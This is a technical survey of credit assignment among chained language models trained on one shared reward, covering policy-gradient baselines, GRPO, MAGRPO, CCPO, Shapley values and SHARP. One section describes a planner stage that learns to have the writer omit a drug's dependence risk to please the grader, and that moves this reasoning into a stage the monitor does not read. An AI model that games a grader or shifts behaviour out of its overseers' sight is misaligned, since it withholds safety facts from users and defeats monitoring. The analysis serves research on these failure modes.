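# Credit assignment between chained models trained from one shared reward

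## Chained models, one shared reward and the policy gradient

A chain of language models splits one task among several models that work in a fixed order. The first model reads the user's request and writes a text, the next reads both the request and that text and adds its own, and the last produces the result the user receives. Developers build chains because specialised models together can answer better, or more cheaply, than one model. Training a chain is harder than training a single model because often only the final result can be judged, so one score has to guide changes to every model, including those whose text the user never sees. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each contributor should change in response to a joint result.

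Two models are enough to show most of the difficulty. A planner reads a question and writes a plan that lists the points an answer should make, in order. A writer reads both and writes the answer. A grader (a program, a person or another model) gives the answer 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not, and the plan gets no score of its own. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use almost the same setup to train models on mathematics problems, with a "Reasoner" that writes a plan and an "Actor" that writes the solution that goes to the grader.

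A stage is a model's place in the chain. Upstream stages act before it, and downstream stages act after it. A stage's message is all the text it writes in one run. The shared reward is a single score used to train every stage.

### From a score to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write after a given input. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems from scores, this distribution is called the model's policy. Each run draws one text from the policy, so the same planner, given the same input, can write a good plan on one run and a bad one on the next.

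Let $x$ be the question, $m_1$ the plan, $m_2$ the answer and $R$ the reward. The planner's policy is $\pi_1(m_1 \mid x)$, with adjustable weights $\theta_1$, and the writer's is $\pi_2(m_2 \mid x, m_1)$, with weights $\theta_2$. Training tries to raise the average reward over questions and sampled messages:

$$J(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \mathbb{E}[R].$$

The weights influence the reward only through sampled text, so there is no formula for the grader's verdict to differentiate. The score-function method, also known as REINFORCE, differentiates the log-probability of the message instead. If $h_k$ is everything that stage $k$ read before writing, its update after one run is

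$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta\, R\, \psi_k, \qquad \psi_k = \nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_k(m_k \mid h_k),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The vector $\psi_k$ points in the direction that makes this particular message more likely. (Statisticians call it the score, which has nothing to do with the grader's score.) A message that preceded a high reward gets a large push in that direction, and one that preceded a reward of zero gets none. The number that multiplies $\psi_k$ is the stage's credit signal. Here it is simply $R$.

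It may look odd to multiply the planner's update by a verdict on somebody else's text. On average, though, it is exactly right. The probability of a whole run is a product, $p(x)\,\pi_1(m_1 \mid x)\,\pi_2(m_2 \mid x, m_1)$, and $\theta_1$ appears in only one of the factors. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J = \sum_{\text{runs}} R\, \nabla_{\theta_1} p(\text{run}) = \sum_{\text{runs}} p(\text{run})\, R\, \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(m_1 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[R\,\psi_1].$$

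The same derivation holds for the writer, with $\theta_2$, and for longer chains. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, state the result for any system of models arranged in layers, with a planner–solver–critic chain as a special case. They call a credit signal gradient-correct when its average update equals the gradient of the shared objective $J$, as it does for the shared reward.

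### The other stages' luck

Updates can be correct on average even when each one is nearly useless. Suppose the planner writes a sound plan half the time, the writer is careful half the time regardless of the plan, and an answer passes only when the plan is sound and the writer is careful, so the pass rate is 1/4. One weight sets the planner's probability of writing a sound plan through a logistic function, so $\psi_1$ is +1/2 after a sound plan and −1/2 after a poor one. Of the four equally likely runs, one produces an update of 1/2 and three produce an update of 0. Their mean is 1/8, which is the true slope of $J$. But half of all sound plans receive no reward because the writer was careless.

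Compare this with what the planner's update would be if somebody knew the worth of each plan. Reinforcement learning calls that worth the advantage: the expected reward given the message, minus the expected reward before the stage wrote it. As Chen and colleagues define it for whole messages,

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_k, m_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_k].$$

A sound plan raises the chance of passing from 1/4 to 1/2 and a poor plan lowers it to 0, so the two advantages are +1/4 and −1/4. Multiplying each advantage by the corresponding $\psi_1$ gives an update of 1/8 in every run.

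The gap between the two signals has a simple form in a chain. When the grader is deterministic, the advantages of the stages add up to the surprise in the reward:

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x] = A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_K.$$

The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add too. In the example, the reward's variance is 3/16, of which the plan accounts for 1/16 and the writing for 2/16. Two thirds of the variance in the planner's credit signal is therefore unrelated to the plan. Ben-Gal and Tong likewise describe the shared reward as carrying "every other agent's luck", and in their measurements the noise grew with team size.

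The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is at most 1/4, however many stages the chain has. As the chain gets longer, the total noise stays bounded, but each stage's share of it shrinks. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) calls this effect credit diffusion and describes it informally, without giving a rate. The sum above explains the effect, at least for chains.

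### Subtracting a baseline

The standard remedy is to subtract something from the reward before multiplying. The amount subtracted is a baseline, $b$. It leaves the average update alone as long as it ignores the stage's own message, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi_k \mid h_k] = \sum_m \pi_k(m \mid h_k)\,\nabla \log \pi_k(m \mid h_k) = \nabla \sum_m \pi_k(m \mid h_k) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

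$$\mathbb{E}[b\,\psi_k \mid h_k] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid h_k]\;\mathbb{E}[\psi_k \mid h_k] = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,\psi_k] = \mathbb{E}[R\,\psi_k] = \nabla_{\theta_k} J.$$

Subtracting a constant $b$ from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the message probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. With $b = 1/4$ in the example, the four updates become 3/8, −1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Their mean is still 1/8, but their variance falls by a third, from 3/64 to 2/64. The −1/8 comes from the run in which a careless writer spoiled a sound plan, and it makes sound plans less likely. Whatever constant is subtracted, the update after a sound plan still depends on whether the writer was careful.

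Much of what follows leans on this proof, so its conditions matter. Ben-Gal and Tong spell out most of them:

1. Given what the stage had read, the baseline's expected value must not depend on the message the stage then wrote: $\mathbb{E}[b \mid h_k, m_k] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid h_k]$.
2. The message must come from the policy that the update is changing. Messages from an older version of the model need reweighting.
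3. Each stage has its own weights. If several stages share one set, the gradient is the sum of their terms. The baseline argument still holds term by term, but no single stage's term is the gradient.
4. No later step may rescale or clip the signal by an amount that depends on the message.

There is also a technical requirement, harmless in practice, that the reward is bounded and that $\psi_k$ and $b$ have finite variance.

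The first condition works differently at the two ends of a chain. The writer's baseline may depend on the plan, because the plan existed before the writer started. It can be 1/2 after a sound plan and 0 after a poor one, which removes the planner's luck from the writer's update. The planner's baseline may not depend on the answer, because the answer depends on the plan. If a baseline could predict the verdict perfectly from the answer, it would equal $R$, the difference between the reward and the baseline would always be zero, and the planner would never learn anything. A baseline can therefore subtract noise from upstream, but noise from downstream has to be averaged out over repeated runs or estimated more carefully.

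### Comparing runs in a group

The cheapest usable baseline comes from running the chain several times on the same question. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) takes $N$ runs and compares each with the mean of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j .$$

The other runs are independent draws, so the first condition holds. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the more common choice for language models, uses the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

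$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j R_j}{\sigma}.$$

Here each run's own reward is part of its baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares this to grading a student on a curve that includes the student's own mark. Strictly, this violates the first condition, but it only scales the update by a constant factor. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that multiplying $R_i$ minus the full mean by $N/(N-1)$ gives the RLOO signal exactly. With eight runs, the update is 7/8 of its proper size, which a slightly larger step corrects.

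Dividing by $\sigma$, however, distorts the gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that $\sigma$ is small when nearly every run passes or nearly every run fails, so very easy and very hard questions get extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a closed form for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups: for each question, the standardised update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, instead of the gradient of $p$ itself. A question with a 2% pass rate then gets about three and a half times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate. GRPO in its original form is therefore not gradient-correct for $J$. Planner and writer still receive the same number in each run, so the distortion changes how much each question counts but not how credit is divided between the stages.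 Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, leaving the plain difference.

In a chain, eight runs on one question contain eight different plans, so the writer's eight answers are responses to different inputs. *MAS-OPD* (2026) raises this as an objection to applying GRPO unchanged to systems of several models. When the update uses only the reward's difference from the group mean, the proof above shows that comparing across plans adds noise but leaves the writer's average update correct, because the other runs' rewards do not depend on this run's answer.

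### Stages and tokens

A message may contain hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so $\psi_k$ is also a sum, and the stage's credit signal multiplies every token's term equally. Deciding how much credit a whole message, such as a plan, deserves for the result is a separate problem from deciding which of its sentences deserve that credit, and a method can address either one without the other. The methods compared here address only the first and treat each message as a single decision.

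Most published work is about the second question or closely related ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 core credit-assignment methods for language models up to July 2026, of which 4 involve several models. The other 52 divide credit within one model's reasoning, or among the turns of one model that uses tools.

The two levels can still interfere. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues found that this favours shorter responses among the correct ones and longer responses among the wrong ones, which breaks the fourth condition. In a chain, the effect on each stage would depend on the length of that stage's messages, so a rule meant for tokens would also change how the stages are trained.

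### MAGRPO and MAPPO

Two methods are the usual starting points and the baselines for newer methods. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, MAGRPO (multi-agent GRPO). MAGRPO runs the whole team several times on one task, subtracts the group's mean return from each run's return, and gives every model the result. It does not divide by the standard deviation, use clipping, or penalize drift from the original model. Each model has its own weights. Under the conditions above, its gradient is therefore correct up to the factor $(N-1)/N$, unlike that of many systems that use GRPO unchanged.

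In the original experiments, the models wrote in parallel, without seeing each other's output. Two 3-billion-parameter coding models produced one Python function, one writing a helper and the other the main function. The reward added up points for structure, syntax and passed tests, plus a bonus when the main function used the helper properly. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, training raised the return from 53.9% to 83.7%. Shared reward clearly taught the models to work together, but the largest gain there was in the bonus for cooperation itself, which rose from 22.7% to 83.4%. The test score rose from 42.5% to 61.6%, still below the 64.8% that a single untrained 7-billion-parameter model reached. On problems chosen because they divide well, the trained pair scored higher than the larger model, 71.2% against 63.4%.

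MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) is an older method that learns its baseline. It builds on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave the team a value network that predicts the coming reward from information about the whole game. This network is used only during training, so its input can include information that individual players cannot see. They compared MAPPO with a version whose value network saw only one player's view, using Hanabi, a cooperative card game scored out of 25. With two players, MAPPO scored 23.9 and the other version 24.0. With five players, MAPPO scored 23.0 and the other version 20.8, as one would expect if a shared baseline matters more when there are more partners who can be lucky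 or unlucky.

In the example, the value network would take the question as input for the planner, and the question plus the plan for the writer. Both uses satisfy the first condition. In practice, however, Yu and colleagues also use generalized advantage estimation, which in its usual settings replaces part of the real reward with the network's own later predictions. That part of the signal is only as correct as the network.

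Choosing between a learned value network and sampled rewards alone is mostly a trade-off between compute and noise. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a central value network as compute-heavy and unstable at the scale of language models, and MAGRPO avoids using one. But *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* returns to learned value networks because methods that rely on sampled rewards alone have high variance and need more samples. Neither approach separates the quality of a planner's plan from what the writer did with it.

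### Free-riding

Economists have long worried that joint rewards encourage free-riding, where one member of a group saves effort and the others share the loss. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem in a group whose members choose their effort in private and whose pay can depend only on what the group produces. Suppose two partners split their takings equally. One of them could bring in 10 by working an extra hour, but would need to be paid more than 6 to make the hour worthwhile. The extra hour would benefit the partners as a whole, but the one who would have to work it doesn't, because their share would be only 5.

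No other way of dividing the output fixes this. Let output be $y$, member $i$'s effort $a_i$ with private cost $v_i(a_i)$, and pay $s_i(y)$, where the payments add up to $y$. Efficient effort requires $\partial y/\partial a_i = v_i'$, but a self-interested member stops where $s_i' \cdot \partial y/\partial a_i = v_i'$. Both can hold only if $s_i' = 1$ for every member, so that each gains the full value of any extra output. But because the payments add up to $y$, their slopes add up to 1. In the teaching notes *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth pay rules, and then gives the general proof. Nobody can see who shirked, so a fall in output must reduce every member's pay by enough to have deterred that member from shirking. Near the efficient point, those cuts add up to more than the output lost, so a team that pays out exactly what it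 earns cannot impose them. The solution is to let total pay differ from output, for instance by paying everyone a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short.

A training reward is a number, so every stage can receive a full copy. The shared-reward rule gives each stage all of $R$, so every slope is 1 and the budget is broken. Ben-Gal and Tong also observe that training signals need not sum to the reward. Even an equal split would do no harm by itself, since half of $R$ gives a gradient half as long that points the same way. The policy gradient maximises a plain average, so risk aversion does not spoil the solution, as Rasmusen (1987) found it can for people in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*.

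Holmstrom's problem recurs when a stage receives a fraction of the reward and also has its own penalty, such as one on the length of its message. A related problem appears when the shares depend on what the stages wrote. Ben-Gal and Tong prove one case of this, in which a router picks one of several candidate answers and only the chosen model receives the reward. This rule trains models to get picked. If two answers are both correct and the router picks the first 80% of the time, the first model receives an average reward of 0.8 despite adding nothing.

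Yet models under a shared reward do sometimes stop contributing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent sets out steps and a reasoning agent carries them out, turn by turn, with one final reward for both. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote blanks or copied what its partner had said. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, but this is a difference of only three problems and proves little. Stronger evidence came from blocking the model's attention to one agent's text and measuring how much the next message changed. By that measure, the reasoning agent's influence fell markedly during training.

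Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss function. ReMA divides each run's update by its number of turns, so the shorter of two continuations with equal reward gets a larger update, and runs with an idle agent tend to be short. This violates the fourth condition and is unrelated to sharing the reward. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. A likely reason is that once the partner does the whole job, every message the idle agent could write has an advantage near zero, so even a correct gradient is near zero and barely changes the agent.

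### When only the final answer is read

The shared reward can also favor answers that leave out safety information. Suppose that a user asks about a sleeping pill and that the grader tends to mark down answers with long warnings. The planner tells the writer to leave out the risk of dependence because warnings lose marks. The writer complies and produces a fluent answer in which every sentence is accurate but the fact the user most needed is missing.

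A monitor checks for unwanted behaviour by reading the messages of some stages but not others. A company might have it read only final answers, because those are what customers see. The planner is then the less-monitored stage, meaning the one whose messages the monitor reads rarely, poorly or, in this case, never. If the writer had reasoned about the grader's habits in the answer, the monitor could have caught it. When the planner does that reasoning in the plan, the monitor sees only an answer with something left out.

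Both routes lead to the same answer and the same $R$. The shared-reward update makes both the plan's instruction and the writer's compliance more likely, because both came before a high reward. Ben-Gal and Tong call gradient correctness "a minimal alignment property". It is minimal because it guarantees only that each stage trains on the chain's reward and nothing else, and that reward includes whatever the grader wrongly rewards. A penalty on what the monitor catches makes the two routes unequal, since the behaviour is now penalised in the answer but not in the plan. If training then moves the behaviour into the plan, that movement to a less-monitored stage is displacement.

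## Scoring a stage by removing or replacing it

The obvious way to find out what a plan was worth is to run the chain again without it. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, built a training signal on that kind of comparison for groups of learning agents that share one reward. Their difference reward takes the team's reward and subtracts what the team would have earned if one agent had taken a default action $c_k$ instead:

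$$D_k = R(m_1,\dots,m_k,\dots,m_K) - R(m_1,\dots,c_k,\dots,m_K).$$

They called it the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

### Two requirements and three defaults

Wolpert and Tumer wanted a training signal to rank an agent's possible actions in the same order as the team's reward does, so that no agent can raise its own score by lowering the team's. They also wanted the signal to depend mainly on the agent's own action, with little noise from its teammates. The shared reward trivially meets the first requirement but does poorly on the second. The difference reward keeps the ranking because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $k$ did, and it is less noisy than the shared reward whenever the same random variation affects both terms.

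Suppose ten models each write one function for a program, each function independently passes its tests half the time, and the reward is the number of functions that pass. The reward has a variance of 10/4, nine tenths of which comes from the functions that model $k$ didn't write. Subtracting the reward the team would get without model $k$'s function leaves only whether that function passed, which has a variance of 1/4.

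The choice of default matters more when the contributions depend on each other. Suppose two models each write one half of a program without seeing the other's work. Each model is right 50% of the time, and the program passes only if both are right. The table shows the first model's signal in the four equally likely cases, and the variance of its update when $\psi_1$ is ±1/2, as it was for the planner.

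| Subtracted from the reward | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Neither right | Variance of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shared reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/64 |
| Reward with the first half deleted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/64 |
| Reward with a correct stock half | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3/64 |
| Average reward over the first model's possible halves | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/64 |

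Deleting the first half leaves a program that cannot run, so the subtracted reward is always 0. A stock half that always works is no better, since the signal then punishes failures and ignores successes. The last row is what Wolpert and Tumer called the aristocrat utility. It keeps the partner's action fixed and averages the reward over everything the agent might have done, weighted by its own policy:

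$$AU_k = R(m_k, m_{-k}) - \sum_{m'} \pi_k(m' \mid h_k)\, R(m', m_{-k}),$$

where $m_{-k}$ stands for the other agents' actions.

All four rows have the same average update, 1/8, because nothing they subtract depends on the first model's half. The aristocrat utility has a third of the variance. No baseline that uses the partner's half can do better here, though Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this holds only when the squared length of $\psi_k$ is uncorrelated with the reward. The average that the aristocrat utility subtracts is also the hardest of the three to compute. A fixed default needs one more evaluation, but a language model can write too many texts to list, so the average has to come from extra samples or a learned estimate.

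These methods keep the teammates' messages fixed while one message changes, which makes sense for agents that act at the same time. In a chain, the grader reads only the answer, so changing the plan while keeping the answer fixed leaves $R$ unchanged, and the planner's difference reward is zero in every run. Measuring the plan's effect requires rerunning the writer on the changed plan.

### With and without the Thinker

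Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do this for a two-stage chain that answers mathematics questions. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads the question and the reasoning and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, goes through three steps for each question:

1. It runs the whole chain several times (four in the experiments) and scores each answer, giving $R_{\text{joint}}$.
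2. It gives the Solver the question alone, the same number of times, and scores those answers, giving $R_{\text{solo}}$.
3. It pairs the runs and subtracts: $\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$.

With pass-or-fail rewards, $\Delta$ is 1 when only the chain passes, −1 when only the lone Solver passes, and 0 when the two results agree. A Thinker whose Solver would have passed anyway gets nothing, which Li and colleagues hope will discourage free-riding.

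The solo run never reads the Thinker's message, so $R_{\text{solo}}$ is a valid baseline, and using $\Delta$ gives the same average update as using the shared reward. Li and colleagues prove that the update also has lower variance if the solo reward is, roughly, closer to the ideal baseline than zero is. For pass-or-fail rewards and vectors $\psi_1$ of similar length, the condition is that the chain passes the question more than half the time.

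But CCPO then normalises $\Delta$ with running statistics, squashes it into a fixed range, subtracts the mean of the group of runs on the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the group mean already removes everything that is constant for a question, including the Solver's solo pass rate, so the solo runs add only random noise. If the chain passes a question 80% of the time and the Solver alone passes it 70% of the time, subtracting a solo run raises the variance of the centred signal from about 0.16 to 0.37. Suppose instead that four joint runs all pass and two of the four solo runs paired with them pass. The shared reward scores the joint runs equally and produces no update. CCPO scores two Thinker messages at about +1 and two at about −1, and the difference comes entirely from solo runs in which the Solver saw none of those messages.

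The squashing is less of a problem than it looks, because the solo result is independent of the Thinker's message and the average squashed signal therefore still rises linearly with that message's chance of success. Squashing does change how much each question counts, as GRPO's division does.

CCPO cannot score the Solver by removal, because a chain without a Solver has no answer to grade. The Solver's score is a mixture of the two results:

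$$r_2 = g\, z_{\text{joint}} + (1-g)\, z_{\text{solo}}.$$

Here the $z$ terms are the normalised rewards, and $g$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the Thinker's average contribution so far. If the Thinker has added nothing on average, $g$ is 1/2. Li and colleagues intend the score to balance joint performance with the Solver's ability to work alone, but its effect depends on which answer it multiplies. If the update applies only to the answer written with the Thinker's help, the solo result is independent of that answer and adds only noise. If the update also covers the solo answer, the Solver is also trained to answer without the Thinker.

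### Results by model

The next table gives accuracy in per cent under shared reward, then under CCPO. The first four rows use GRPO, and the last three use GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

| Models | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 / 61.0 | – | 20.0 / 35.0 | 43.9 / 41.6 | 13.6 / 14.7 |
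| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 / 53.4 | – | 25.0 / 35.0 | 38.7 / 39.5 | 16.5 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 / 77.6 | 13.3 / 10.0 | 57.5 / 45.0 | 57.7 / 59.7 | 24.6 / 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B base | 78.0 / 79.4 | 13.3 / 6.7 | 42.5 / 52.5 | 58.7 / 57.4 | 26.8 / 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (GSPO) | 57.8 / 59.2 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 42.5 / 42.5 | 46.2 / 47.0 | 16.2 / 15.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B (GSPO) | 87.0 / 84.4 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 82.5 / 80.0 | 73.3 / 73.8 | 27.9 / 30.2 |
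| Olmo 3 7B with Qwen2.5 1.5B (GSPO) | 87.2 / 87.0 | 33.3 / 36.7 | 72.5 / 80.0 | 69.1 / 68.3 | 27.9 / 30.2 |

With GRPO, CCPO wins 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500. With GSPO, it wins 7 of 15, ties 3 and loses 5. Each number comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than shared reward. The gains on MATH500 are 5 to 11 problems out of 500. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so even large swings in score involve few of them. Qwen2.5 7B's fall from 57.5% to 45.0% is a difference of five problems.

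Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker at test time from chains trained with CCPO. Accuracy on MATH500 fell in all three models, from 61.0% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 53.4% to 52.0% for Llama and from 77.6% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, so the Solvers do use what the Thinkers write. But the Llama and Qwen2.5 7B Solvers alone scored slightly higher than the complete chains trained on shared reward (51.8% and 75.4%). These margins of one and three problems are too small to settle anything, but they give no sign that better Thinkers produced CCPO's gain in those two models.

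### The removal shift

Removing a stage changes what every later stage reads. A Solver that normally receives a page of reasoning from the planner now gets only the question, and it may respond in a way it never would in a normal run, either by working the problem out itself or by struggling. Removal therefore compares the plan with no plan, but training needs to compare it with the other plans the planner might have written.

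The difference between those two comparisons is a single number. Write $R_\varnothing$ for the reward when stage $k$'s message is empty. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R - R_\varnothing \mid h_k, m_k] = A_k + B_k, \qquad B_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_k] - \mathbb{E}[R_\varnothing \mid h_k].$$

$A_k$ is the advantage of the message, and $B_k$ is the value of having the stage at all. Removing stage $k$ changes the distribution of what a later stage reads. Chen and colleagues measure this change by total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and prove two bounds. First, if the later stage's prompt contains the message word for word, the distance is at least one minus the probability that stage $k$ writes nothing. Models almost never write nothing, so the distance is close to 1. Second, $B_k$ is at most that distance times the difference between the highest and lowest expected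 rewards across the later stage's possible inputs. Extra runs make the estimate of $B_k$ more precise but don't reduce $B_k$ itself.

$B_k$ does not depend on which message the stage wrote, so it shifts the credit for every alternative at that stage by the same amount and does not change their order. It also has no effect on the average update or on comparisons between runs that share the same input. However, it can make comparisons of credit between stages or between questions misleading. A planner that earns +0.3 on one question and −0.1 on another may have written equally good plans by its own standard, because having a plan may help the writer more on one question than on the other.

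Chen and colleagues measured the offset on 150 MATH500 questions, using a three-stage chain (a Reasoner, an Actor and a Verifier). For each question they sampled four Reasoner messages, finished the run four times from each, and compared the average reward with that of runs in which the Reasoner's message was empty. The most informative cases are 52 questions on which the Reasoner strongly influenced the final answer and its four messages earned different rewards. The offset on these questions averaged only +0.02, but the middle half of the values ran from −0.08 to +0.19, and the average absolute value was 0.20. Some of that is sampling error, but the true values of alternative messages at the opening stage of the same chain have a standard deviation of only about 0.12, so the offset on a single question can easily be larger than the difference between a good message and an ordinary one.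 On another 23 questions the four messages all earned the same reward, mostly because every run passed or every run failed, and the offset was exactly zero on 22 of them.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the empty message with a fixed placeholder and found no detectable difference (p = 0.92). At least in this chain, then, using a placeholder did not remove the shift.

### The Shapley value

Removing one stage at a time can also assign the stages more credit in total than the chain's own score. Suppose a chain passes 70% of the time, its writer alone passes 40% of the time, and a plan with no writer never passes. Removing the planner lowers the pass rate by 30 points and removing the writer lowers it by 70, so the two stages get 100 points of credit for a chain that scores 70.

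The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, fixes the total. It adds the members of a team one by one, in every possible order, notes how much the team's value rises when each member joins, and averages over the orders. If $v(S)$ is the value of the group $S$ and the team $N$ has $n$ members,

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

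Two stages have only two orders:

| Order | Planner adds | Writer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, then writer | 0 | 0.7 |
| Writer, then planner | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The credits now sum to 0.7. Members that contribute equally always get equal credit, and a member that never changes the result gets none. This is the only rule that has all these properties and also makes the credits for two games played together equal the sums of the credits for each game.

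Ben-Gal and Tong show that when the members of a team interact, no single score for each member can add up to the value of every group. In their example, two agents are each worth 0 alone but worth 1 together. Each agent's score would have to be 0 to match its value alone, so the two scores cannot add up to 1 for the pair. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly by giving each agent 1/2, but this is only the average of the 0 an agent adds without its partner and the 1 it adds with its partner.

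In the two-stage chain the planner's Shapley value is simply half its removal credit, because a plan without a writer earns nothing. As a credit signal it points the right way and is half as long. With three stages it can point the wrong way. Consider a planner, a writer and a checker, and two styles of plan. Bold plans lead to more mistakes, but the checker catches most of them:

| Pass rate | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
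|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Without the checker | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The chain that users get does better with bold plans. But the planner's Shapley value puts a weight of 1/3 on what the plan adds to the writer and checker together, and 1/6 on what it adds to the writer alone. (The other terms are zero, since nothing passes without a writer.) Switching from cautious to bold therefore changes the planner's credit by

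$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.9-0.8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.3-0.7) \approx -0.03.$$

Training on this signal would make the planner more cautious and the full chain worse, because part of the planner's reward now comes from a chain that has no checker and that nobody intends to deploy.

Ben-Gal and Tong explain why, under removal, only the credit for leaving one stage out of the full system is guaranteed to be gradient-correct. This credit subtracts a quantity from the actual run's reward, and a suitable subtraction does not change the gradient. The other terms in a Shapley average compare two reduced systems, neither of which is the actual run.

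They also describe a fix, which is to average over the messages the missing agents would write under their current policies, instead of deleting those messages. Each term of the Shapley average is then gradient-correct, and so is the average, because its weights sum to one. For agents that act at the same time, one of the terms is the aristocrat utility. In a chain, where only one stage acts at a time, the whole construction reduces to the advantage $A_k$.

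### Blame in failed runs

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on Shapley values only when a run succeeds. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. To value a group of agents, the method would replay the original run up to the first message from an agent outside the group. From then on, the agents in the group would write new messages, while those outside it would produce a fixed baseline output.

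When a run fails, the reward is 0 and the stages' credits must sum to 0, which Yang and colleagues argue blurs responsibility. For example, suppose a chain of a planner and a writer fails on a question that the writer would have got right alone. The planner's Shapley value is −1/2, which seems fair, but the writer's is +1/2, even though its answer in the chain was wrong.

A proposed alternative to Shapley values is to look for the first error. A judge reads the run up to a given message and decides whether it is still on track. A binary search over the messages finds where the run went wrong, and training then teaches the model to prefer a better message at that point. Later messages that try to repair the damage can still earn credit. However, a repair can make the search miss the first error. Suppose a run of eight messages goes wrong at the second, recovers at the fourth and goes wrong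 again at the sixth. A binary search that starts at the fourth message finds the run on track, searches only the later messages and blames the sixth. In a short chain, the judge can avoid this by checking every message.

The zero-sum problem comes from requiring credits to add up to the raw reward. Advantages instead add up to the reward minus the chain's expected reward. If a chain passes 70% of the time, the advantages in a failed run therefore add up to −0.7 rather than 0.

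### SHARP

SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy), the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), takes its name from the Shapley value but removes only one agent at a time. A planner splits a question into subtasks, workers search the web or run code, and the planner reads what they found and answers. One model with 8 billion parameters plays every role, with a different prompt for each. For each worker, SHARP masks the worker's output, lets the rest of the run produce an answer, and takes the difference in reward:

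$$\text{credit}_w = R - R_{\setminus w}.$$

The planner gets a multiple $\lambda$ of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. Each role's total reward is 0.9 times the shared reward, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for making valid tool calls. SHARP then standardises the totals within each group of runs.

For a worker, the credit term essentially subtracts another baseline, as long as the masked run contains no trace of what the worker wrote. When SHARP masks one agent, it keeps the other agents' messages. If the planner read the masked worker's findings before assigning a later subtask, the remaining text may reveal them, in which case the subtracted reward depends on the message that masking was supposed to remove.

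The planner's term, by contrast, rewards the planner for making its workers indispensable. Suppose one plan sends the same question to two workers as a cross-check, and another gives each worker half of the facts. Both plans lead to a correct answer, so they earn the same shared reward. The planner earns no bonus for the first plan, because the answer stays correct when either worker is masked. The second plan earns the full bonus, since masking either worker ruins the answer. SHARP therefore trains the planner to drop the cross-check.

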